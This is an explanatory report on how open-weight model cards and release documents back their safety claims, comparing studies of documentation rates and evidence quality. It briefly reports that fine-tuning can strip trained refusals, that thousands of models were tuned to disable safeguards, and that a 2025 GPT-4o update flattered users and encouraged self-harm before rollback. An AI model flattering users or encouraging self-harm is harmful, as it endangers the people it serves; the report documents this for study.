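# How Safety Claims in Open Model Release Documentation Are Substantiated

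## Release documents and the safety claims in them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. "Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source" because developers can publish the weights while keeping the training data and code private, and most do. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the open-source definition requires. People who download such a model can run it but cannot trace how training produced its behavior, so they depend on the developer's documentation to explain it.

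Developers mostly post their weights on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Developers also publish documents with the weights, and these often include safety claims, which are statements that the model is "safe", "safer" than an earlier one, or "aligned", meaning roughly that it behaves as its makers intend. The published evidence for these claims ranges from pages of test results to none at all.

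### What comes with the weights

Most people first see the model card, a page on the hub that describes the model's uses, performance and limits. Its readers are mainly people deciding whether to use the model. The technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built and tested the model, and its readers are mostly researchers and other developers. For Gemma 4, a 2026 family of open-weight models, Google DeepMind published both a card on Hugging Face, *Gemma 4 31B*, and a full paper, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The paper does not supply the safety evidence that the card leaves out. The passage on safety results is nearly the same in both, and neither version gives any figures.

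A licence sets out what others may legally do with the weights, which matters most to companies that want to build on them. An acceptable use policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses, meant for anyone who runs the model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, object to lumping all these papers together as "transparency", because they do different jobs: the card informs, the policy sets norms, the licence creates legal terms. Some developers write the policy into a licence of their own, as Meta does for its Llama models. Others publish it separately. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but does not refer to it in their model cards, so a person who reads only the card will not learn that it exists. (How far a separate policy binds anyone depends on the licence.)

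Some developers also release a companion filter, a second model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. One example is ShieldGemma 2, which assigns safety labels to images. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes it as a content moderator for users' inputs, the main model's outputs, or both. The filter protects only systems whose operators install it.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a standard permissive licence and a short usage policy. The company had issued "system cards" for earlier models, but it titled this document the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), explaining that other people would build and run the systems around these models and make their own decisions about keeping those systems safe.

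### Where the model card came from

Model cards are older than today's open-weight chatbots. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that every released model should come with a record of one to two pages. They presented the idea at a conference on fairness in January 2019. They were concerned that systematic errors in software for tasks such as face recognition, hiring and policing had been discovered only after the software was in use. They cite Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial systems could not detect her face and then helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

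They laid out nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, meaning the groups and conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

None of the nine model card sections proposed by Mitchell and colleagues is about safety as such. The closest is ethical considerations, where they suggest that developers identify risks and harms and state their likelihood and size. Their proposal set stricter standards for measurement than much of today's documentation meets. They wanted results broken down by group, confidence intervals where possible, test data that outsiders could obtain, and a new card for every version. One of their two sample cards covers a toxic comment classifier. The classifier's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian",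 and its fifth did much better, so a card for either version would have misinformed users of the other.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership, including engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and recommended supplementing them with outside audits and adversarial testing.

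Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes the card as a text file, README.md, in the model's folder, with a header of machine-readable fields followed by free text. In the header, developers can list the language, licence, training datasets, test results, the model from which this one derives, and any newer version. The hub's software reads these fields, so visitors can filter models by licence or follow a link from a modified model to the original. Developers normally put safety information in the free text, which these filters do not cover.

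Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has a section headed "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and suggests that someone trained to think about technology and society, such as a lawyer or a sociologist, should write the parts on bias and risk. Developers can report tests for harm in an optional section, the "Societal Impact Assessment", which includes prompts such as "Is this model safe for kids to use? Why or why not?" In a user study by Hugging Face, readers turned to the section on bias, risks and limitations second, and writers found it the most challenging section.

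Hugging Face's course material, *Building a model card*, tells developers that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reported that, at the time, the hub labelled whatever README a developer uploaded "Model Card" and displayed it without checking its contents. Developers may also no longer write the card themselves, since Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* offers them a tool that lets a coding agent handle the upload, the metadata and the card.

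### Why open weights change what a claim can mean

When a company runs a model on its own servers, a claim that the model is safe can cover the whole service, including the filters around the model, the monitoring of users and the ability to fix problems later. A developer that releases open weights hands over a file, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what is lost as a result.

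Anyone who has the weights can easily disable filters outside the model. Safeguards trained into the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, are harder to remove, but a user can undo them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. According to the paper, this works on any model, given enough fine-tuning and enough data. The paper counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer usually cannot see this happening, because the copies run on other people's machines.

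A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and restored the previous version after outside evaluation showed that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

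The difference between open and closed models is one of degree. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, also work on closed models, and some companies let customers fine-tune them. Openness also makes safety claims easier to check, because outsiders can test the exact file the developer released. But a claim like "the model refuses harmful requests" is narrower for an open-weight model, because it covers only the unaltered file and may be false of a modified copy.

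### Six kinds of safety claim

Developers do not label their safety claims by type, so the categories below are this report's own. The claims are separated because each type needs different evidence. A single sentence in a model card can belong to more than one category.

| Kind | Typical wording | What the developer asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "We applied safety training" | It took a certain step |
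| Behaviour | "Refuses harmful requests" | The model responds in a certain way |
| Comparison | "Safer than its predecessor" | One model does better than another |
| Capability | "Below a danger threshold" | The model lacks a dangerous level of skill |
| Marginal risk | "Adds little to what exists" | The release changes little |
| Disclaimer | "May produce harmful content" | Harm remains possible |

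Process claims are the easiest to make. Google DeepMind reports that it filtered child sexual abuse material and certain personal information out of Gemma 4's training data, and OpenAI reports that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss's. Both statements may be accurate without showing whether the filtering worked.

Supporting a behaviour claim requires putting requests to the model and judging its answers. Google DeepMind writes that Gemma 4 "produced minimal policy violations" but gives no number. OpenAI publishes a table showing the share of gpt-oss-120b's answers that a grading model judged not to be unsafe. On OpenAI's harder set of test conversations, that share ranged from 0.692 for requests about non-violent crime to 0.967 for sexual content involving minors. A comparison claim requires testing two models in this way under the same conditions.

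Capability claims describe what a model can do, regardless of whether it would refuse. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-120b does not reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI systems. For open-weight models, such claims may be more reliable than claims about refusals, because removing the refusals won't reveal a skill the model lacks. But fine-tuning can also add skills, so the evidence has to include tests on altered models.

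A marginal-risk claim depends on what else is available. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of its tests. Two of the models in that comparison, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were released during the testing, which made the claim easier to defend. The weakness of the argument is that if every developer compares its model with the latest release from another developer, the overall risk can increase greatly in small steps even if every claim is true.

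Disclaimers warn of harm, but they serve some of the same purpose as safety claims because they shift responsibility to the user. Chae and colleagues call phrases such as "may generate harmful content" non-operational because the developer names no test, no observed failure and no conditions under which safety gets worse. Such a disclaimer applies to practically every language model, so readers learn nothing from it about the model being released.

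### "Model B is safer than Model A"

Suppose a developer releases Model A and, a year later, Model B, and writes in the new model card, "Model B is safer than Model A." Claims of this type are common. A reader would need to know six things to check this one.

- Which harms? Model B may be better at declining to write threats and worse at declining to explain a crime. On OpenAI's harder test set, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.832 against 0.695 for the closed model o4-mini on threatening harassment, but 0.817 against 0.845 on violent crime.
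- Which test? Another test can reverse the order. When users tried to trick the models into overriding the operator's instructions, gpt-oss-120b held out in 0.780 of cases and o4-mini in 0.917.
- Which score, and how precise is it? If Model A gives 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts and Model B gives 6, the rates are 5% and 3%. A gap of that size could easily be chance.
- Which version? Developers often release a raw pre-trained model, a version trained to follow instructions and compressed copies of each, and these can behave differently. Other people then add their own: Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, by the count that 凤凰网 reported.
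- Which conditions? The result can depend on whether filters were on, what standing instructions the model had, how many attempts the tester made, and whether anyone had altered the weights.
- Who tested? A developer grading its own model has an interest in the outcome, and can choose which results to publish.

In the model card for the pre-trained Gemma 4 31B, Google DeepMind writes that the new models "significantly outperform Gemma 3 and 3n models in improving safety" while rarely refusing without good reason. It lists five areas of harm that its policies cover, including hate speech and harassment, and says that it worked with internal safety teams and tested without safety filters. It does not name the tests or give a safety score for either generation. Nor does it specify whether the safety results come from the pre-trained model or the one trained to follow instructions. For capability,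 by contrast, the same page has a long table of named benchmarks, in which Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, and Gemma 3 27B scores 67.6%.

The claim may well be right. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tested three generations and found that Gemma 4 was the safest but Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2, so a newer model cannot be assumed to be safer.

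## How often model hub pages mention safety at all

The Gemma 4 model card gives little evidence for its safety claim, but many pages on Hugging Face don't mention safety at all. Since 2022, researchers' estimates have ranged from under 1% of model cards having a section on ethics to about 75% having "safety-specific fields". Most of that gap comes from differences in which models the researchers counted and what they accepted as a mention.

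### The first counts, 2022 to 2024

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, surveyed the 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. They found that 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers searched the headings and text of each model card for keywords and sorted what they found into seven kinds of section. For example, they counted a mention of CO2 as a section on environmental impact. None of the seven was about safety. The closest was limitations, which 17.4% of cards had, while 74.3% had a section on training. The share with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for model type.

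A smaller study from the same year, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023), examined a random sample of 378 cards by hand. Two of the authors sorted the cards' sections under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. They found model details in 93.7% of the cards and ethical considerations in 0.3%, or one card. The choice of heading may have lowered the second figure, since Hugging Face's own template uses "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" instead.

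Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, studied the same question when the hub was about nine times larger. They started with 700,072 models from June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that seemed ready to use. A model qualified if its card had detailed instructions, if it worked with Hugging Face's training or deployment tools, or if its page had a "Use this model" feature. Of these, 15.9% had documentation of any evaluation and 2.2% of risks and limitations.

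### Three recent counts

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call "safety-specific fields". They also searched the cards for words associated with twelve kinds of risk from a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183.

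In July 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reported a much larger count, covering 97,940 models. The researchers produced an "AI bill of materials" for each model, which is a machine-readable inventory of its origins, data, licence and known risks, similar to the component lists that software companies keep. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, that reads a model's page and fills in a fixed set of fields. The tool filled in the safety risk assessment field for 9,555 models (9.76%) and the technical limitations field for 16.74%.

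Among text-generation models, which made up most of the sample, 9.4% had something in the safety field, about the same as the overall rate. The rate was 21% for models that take both images and text and produce text, and 7% for models that generate images from text.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, studied 100 Hugging Face model cards and graded the coverage of each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation and about 60% had something on bias and fairness, but the researchers found this coverage often superficial. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its performance measures and the computing power it needs.

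| Study | What the researchers counted | What they accepted as a mention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, July 2022 | A section on ethical considerations | 0.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | A risk section with real text in it | 2.2% |
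| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any text on safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | "Safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Content in a safety risk field | 9.76% |

### Why the figures differ

The two figures differ partly because they have different denominators. The 17.4% from Liang and colleagues is a share of model cards, and more than half of the models had no card. As a share of all models, it is about 7.5%. Chakraborti and colleagues counted models without a card as having no risk documentation, so their 2.2% should be compared with the 7.5%.

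Placeholder text explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Some software libraries automatically create a card with the standard headings and a line such as "More information needed" under each. A search for headings can count such a card as having a section on risks. Chakraborti and colleagues say in the peer-reviewed version of their study, *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), that they removed this text. After doing so, they found far less risk documentation than Liang and colleagues had, even as a share of cards. Part of the decline may also be real, because the hub had grown so much between the studies and individuals, rather than organisations, had contributed about 88% of the usable models.

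Cards for popular models are much more likely to have a limitations section. The clearest evidence comes from the survey by Liang and colleagues, because they applied the same method to every card on the same date. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39.0% of cards had a limitations section, more than twice the overall share. Chae and colleagues studied only 500 models, fewer than one in 5,000 of those on the hub, and these were likely to have the fullest documentation.

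The measured rate depends on the detection method as well as the sample. The tool that Erfan and colleagues used left the "intended use" field empty for all 97,940 models. This cannot be accurate, since Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a section on intended use in 52.4% of their sample. The tool must be missing text that a human reader would find, and it may be missing text on safety too. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The 9.76% figure is therefore probably too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

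Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the 100 model cards they examined, including 97 for information about how to use the model. Software that searches for a fixed set of headings will miss many sections.

Automated counts can also be too high. Almost every model in the study by Erfan and colleagues had something in its description field, but only 211 models, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description rather than filler.

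Closer reading should avoid these mistakes, but the samples are small. Mamirov and colleagues chose cards covering "diverse model types" but do not explain how they selected them or whether people or language models graded them, so their 65% may not hold for the hub as a whole. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten cards against a list of ethical requirements. Five came from a set that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on the hub. Four of the praised cards assessed the risks of using the model to some extent, compared with two of the trending ones. Measures to protect security or privacy were rare in both groups.

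These figures also cannot show whether documentation is improving. The share was 2.2% in 2024 and 9.76% in 2026, but the later study excluded models with 100 downloads or fewer and used a different tool. Most cards for the most popular models probably mention safety or risk, but the share across the whole hub is probably below a fifth.

### What keyword counts miss

Chae and colleagues do not define "safety-specific fields". The only measure of safety content they describe is their keyword search, so the 75.2% may be the share of models whose cards contained at least one keyword. If so, the figure depends heavily on the keyword list, which they publish in full.

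Many words on the list are ordinary words that can appear in a model card without any discussion of safety. "Capabilities" is listed under information security, and the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit". A card containing the phrase "improved reasoning capabilities" would therefore count as mentioning both. These two categories had the most matches, and performance claims may be part of the reason. "Synthetic" is on the list for obscene and abusive content, so a mention of training on synthetic data would count there. "Environment" is on the list for environmental impact, although in a model card it often refers to a software set-up.

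The list also leaves out the most obvious terms. It does not include "safe", "safety", "refusal", "jailbreak" or "aligned". Consider four sentences that a developer might write:

- "The model may produce hateful text."
- "We did not test whether the model produces hateful text."
- "The model produced hateful text in 3 of 1,000 test conversations."
- "The model refused 97% of the requests in our jailbreak test."

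The first three each count as one mention because each contains one word beginning with "hate". Of those three, only the third is a measured result. The fourth is also a measured result, but it would not count because it contains no word from the list.

When Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in limitations sections by topic, they found disclaimers in 11.6% of the sections overall but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most-downloaded models. These popular models were also more likely to have a limitations section. A typical disclaimer is a warning that a model is for demonstration only and should not be treated as a diagnostic tool. Because a mention of safety may be only a disclaimer, a higher count of mentions is weak evidence that more developers have tested their models for harm. Finding out how many have done so requires grading the evidence itself.

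Keyword totals also tend to rise with the length of a card. Chae and colleagues use the number of matches to measure the depth of a card's documentation, but a card with twice as much text about installing the model will probably have more matches too.

### Which developers mention safety

Chae and colleagues found that, among their 500 models, the developer was the best guide to how many safety words a card contained. Cards from Meta and Google had more, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. When they mapped the cards by text similarity, cards from the same developer tended to group together. Some of this grouping is expected because developers often reuse their templates, but it does suggest that in-house habits shape what developers write.

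Download counts, by contrast, explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety words. Widely used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI included both sparsely and thoroughly documented ones. People who choose a model for its popularity therefore cannot assume that its documentation is better.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a set of 66,909 and found that the popular ones had longer cards. The median was 451 words for the top tenth by downloads and 234 for the bottom four-fifths. This is compatible with the result from Chae and colleagues, who looked for differences among 500 models that were all very popular. Documentation can differ between popular and obscure models even if popularity doesn't predict differences among the most popular ones.

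The studies also measured different things. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model and its page, such as code examples and links to papers, but none was about safety. They also ran a keyword check on 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. Those cards were unusually long even for popular models, with a median of more than 1,000 words, so two-thirds is probably an overestimate for popular models in general.

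The two studies agree on the importance of the developer. Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict a model's popularity from the features of its page. Its accuracy fell when they trained it on one group of models and tested it on another, and it fell slightly more when the groups differed by type of publisher, such as companies and universities, than when they differed by type of task, such as language and vision. They infer that release practices vary more by publisher than by task.

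It is also unclear whether good documentation makes a model popular or whether popular models simply get more attention from their developers. Liang and colleagues tested the first possibility with an experiment in November 2022. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of the authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models that they had left alone as a control group. Their estimate of the effect was:

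effect = change in downloads with new cards − change in downloads without them

They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, though the researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. A result from only 16 models is weak evidence that writing a card attracts users. The experiment also tested whole cards, so it does not show whether a section on risks would attract users or put them off.

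Whether a model's developers provide other kinds of documentation is a better predictor of whether they document risks than the model's popularity. Chakraborti and colleagues analysed 7,092 models whose size and training data were public, of which 7.86% documented risks. The odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high for models that also reported an evaluation, after the researchers accounted for factors such as model size and team size. For models that reported their carbon emissions, the odds were almost nine times as high. A carbon figure has nothing to do with whether a model is harmful, so the most likely explanation is that some developers fill in the whole template and others skip most of it.

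Erfan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the model pages that included a licence, a dataset and a link to a paper, 28.57% had something in the safety field, compared with 1.33% of pages with none of the three.

Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. For each standard deviation increase in a model's average score, the odds that its card documented risks were 53.4% lower. The researchers suspect that competing for rank draws effort away from looking for weaknesses. Only about 69 of the 789 models had cards that documented any risks, so this estimate rests on a small number of cases.

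Companies on the leaderboard were also less likely than other developers to document risks. In the larger group of 7,092 models, being a company made no clear difference. The fuller cards that Chae and colleagues found at Google and Meta therefore seem to reflect the habits of those two developers rather than those of companies in general.

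## How much evidence developers attach to their claims

A model card that mentions bias may contain a measured result or only a warning, and keyword counts don't distinguish the two. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded the evidence itself. They compared what developers published for 186 open and closed model releases with 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. On a scale from 0 to 3, first-party reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. Their revised study for a 2026 conference used 248 later sources, and the averages were 0.77 and 2.64.

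These averages make the gap look wider than it is, because developers got a zero for every subject they left out, while outsiders were graded only on subjects they had chosen to test.

### The scale from 0 to 3

Reuel and colleagues graded each report on seven kinds of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- uneven performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
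- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Only some of these overlap with safety claims, mainly bias, sensitive content and privacy. The researchers left out joint evaluations with outside testing bodies because those mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. A developer could therefore publish a lot about those dangers and still score poorly here.

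| Grade | Standard | Invented example, on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject | "The model is strong at mathematics and coding." |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We checked the model for social bias." |
| 2 | A result with little about the method | "The model scores 88% on a social bias benchmark." |
| 3 | Enough detail to interpret the result | "With no system prompt, the model gave the stereotyped answer to 9% of 2,000 questions, which we publish with our scoring code and which cover only US stereotypes." |

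The rules for the two kinds of cost are looser. A developer gets a 1 for stating technical details that a reader could use to estimate the cost, such as the type of chip and the running time.

By this standard, Google DeepMind's statement that Gemma 4 "produced minimal policy violations" would probably get a 1, while OpenAI's table of scores for gpt-oss-120b would get at least a 2.

Reuel and colleagues graded how fully a developer reported a test, not whether the test was sound or the model did well on it. A developer can get a 3, the top grade, for fully describing a poor benchmark.

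The grading seems fairly reliable. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the grading, and a second person independently graded 390 items. The two graders agreed exactly on 85.4% of those items and were within one point on 96.2%.

### Which subjects developers leave out

Half of the release reports had nothing about sensitive content, which was the subject developers covered most often. About two-thirds had nothing about bias.

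| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Uneven performance | 65.1% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 465 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 91.9% | 0 |

Google had the highest average score, 1.30, followed by Meta with 1.18. Both averages are closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result, although individual releases did better. Google's reporting on PaLM 2, a closed model from 2023, scored 3 on five of the seven subjects. DeepSeek averaged 0.77, OpenAI 0.74, Alibaba 0.33 and Mistral 0.32, while xAI and Tencent scored zero on every subject. All ten Alibaba releases in the study were open-weight, and none of their documentation mentioned bias.

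Environmental reporting raised Meta's overall average considerably. Meta averaged 2.75 on that subject and about 0.9 across the other six.

Openness made little difference to the subjects closest to safety. In a statistical model that adjusted for the developer, its country and the type of organisation, reports on open-weight models gave more detail about financial costs and probably about environmental ones. There was no clear difference for bias or sensitive content. (This analysis also included third-party reports.)

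### How far the comparison with outsiders holds

If a developer publishes nothing about privacy when it releases a model, its report gets a 0 for privacy, but if no outsider tests the model's privacy, there is no third-party entry to lower the third-party average. Labour is the extreme case, where developers' release reports have 186 grades, nearly all zero, and third parties have none.

The tables in the revised study allow a rough correction. The 186 reports and seven subjects give 1,302 grades, of which 873 were zeros, so developers reported something about 33% of the time. The averages for each type of organisation imply an overall average of about 0.56 at release. (The 0.77 is higher because it includes what developers published later.) The average for the cases where developers did report something follows from:

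average of all grades = share above zero × average of the grades above zero

0.56 ≈ 0.33 × 1.7

Developers that reported anything at release therefore scored about 1.7 on average, compared with 2.64 for outsiders. Excluding the cases where developers reported nothing closes roughly half of the gap.

The correction can also be made in the opposite direction, by giving third parties a zero for every subject that nobody tested. Reuel and colleagues then score third-party coverage of DeepSeek's models at 1.52 and DeepSeek's own reports at 0.77. For Google, the scores are 2.11 and 1.30. This method still favours third parties, because one detailed study is enough to give a subject a high score.

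Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They kept only peer-reviewed papers from their search for third-party research, but included blog posts and press releases in the first-party material. A paper devoted to bias also has more room to explain its method than a release report that covers many subjects. Just over half of the third-party entries concern sensitive content, which one interviewee described as easier to define and measure than the other subjects.

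Outsiders' entries score much lower on topics where only the developer has the information. Their entries on financial costs averaged 1.0, well below their averages for bias and sensitive content. Outsiders can test a model for hate speech even if the developer reports nothing about it, but testing can't show how much the developer paid its data labellers.

The researchers report that the first-party disadvantage persists across all seven subjects in their statistical model, but their results support this for only six. For labour, which had no third-party entries to compare, the estimate is close to zero and very uncertain. The model also counts developers' silences as zeros, so it does not remove the problem with the comparison.

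The rates of silence are the more useful finding for judging release documents, since they do not depend on what outsiders chose to test.

### Less evidence in newer releases

Developers reported less about several of these subjects over time. The average grade for environmental costs was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.50 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.50 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter.

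These quarterly averages are unreliable because only four models in the study came out in the third quarter of 2022, and the mix of developers changed from quarter to quarter. Comparing releases from one developer is more informative, and Meta's Llama models show the clearest fall. The grades below come from the November 2025 version of the study by Reuel and colleagues.

| Release | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
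|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3, December 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Meta went from reporting detailed results on bias and sensitive content to mentioning them vaguely or not at all. However, it resumed detailed environmental reporting after Llama 3, against the general trend in environmental reporting. This suggests that Meta's documentation did not become less thorough in every area.

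Google's open-weight Gemma models followed a similar course on bias, where Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 each scored 2 and Gemma 3 scored 0. On sensitive content, the first two also scored 2, and Gemma 3 scored 1. The Gemma 4 model card continues this pattern, with safety claims but no safety figures.

The companies may have run the same tests without publishing the results. A reader of the release documents cannot tell whether they did this or tested less.

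### What developers said about their incentives

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about why reporting was so thin. Five worked at for-profit companies, two worked at non-profits, and the rest came from universities and civil society. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad.

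An interviewee who evaluates models at a university said that sensitive content gets more attention because companies understand the risk to their reputation. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker right away, while uneven performance across groups is less obvious.

Some of the barriers are practical. One interviewee complained that most of these subjects lacked meaningful tests and that designing new ones was very time-consuming. Another mentioned a shortage of research staff. These explanations are plausible for privacy and labour, but they do not explain the drop in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do.

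The interviews are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional contacts and then by referral. Following their interview guide, they showed the charts before asking what had caused the trends, so interviewees were explaining a pattern they had just been shown. Still, the comments about product adoption and regulation fit the results, since developers reported most about the subject that worries their customers.

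### Open-weight developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which covered topics from training data to usage policies. Each company's score was based on one flagship model, and five of the 13 models were open-weight. This was the third edition of the index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023.

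The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, partly because the test was harder. 55 of the indicators were new, and the researchers had tightened others. Meta's score fell by 29 points.

Five of the indicators concern risks. A company gets a point for each of these:

- listing the risks it considered
- testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release
- publishing the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests
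- naming the outside bodies that tested the model before release
- naming the outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks

Another five concern mitigations, meaning safeguards that developers add after the main training, and four concern capabilities.

| Developer and open-weight model | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 75% | 60% | 60% |
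| DeepSeek, R1 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Average for all 13 companies | 40% | 32% | 37% |

DeepSeek and Meta each got their only risk point for listing risks. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all failed to meet the standard for publishing the results of risk tests at release. Only four of the 13 companies met it (IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI), whereas 12 published capability results. IBM alone gave outsiders what they needed to repeat its risk tests.

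According to Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the open-weight developers outscored the closed ones overall and in each of the three main areas. Their advantage on risks, though, comes from IBM. The five open-weight developers average 40% and the eight closed ones about 28%, but without IBM the open-weight average drops to 25%. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three open-weight developers that Wan and colleagues describe as among the most influential, scored worst.

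Companies can raise their scores on the index somewhat by cooperating with the researchers. Seven companies, including IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta, filled in a report for the researchers, who compiled the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Every company could then respond to its draft score. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average before publication, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Meta did not score well even though it had filled in a report.

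A company can also earn points for facts it disclosed in its report to the index, which someone downloading the model may never see. This may be why AI21 Labs scores well on risks in the index, while Reuel and colleagues gave its one release in their study a 0 for bias and a 1 for sensitive content.

Different scoring methods can rank the same developer very differently. Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models grade it by majority vote. They ran it on 50 models and put Meta and xAI among the top developers, with about 80% of the available points. Wan and colleagues gave xAI no points on risks and 14 out of 100 overall, which tied it for last place.

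The two scores cover different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, but they also give points for stating a model's architecture or release date. They looked at Grok 4.1, a later xAI model than the Grok 3 in the index. Automated grading may also be too generous. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for company disclosures, it found useful material that people had missed but also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove.

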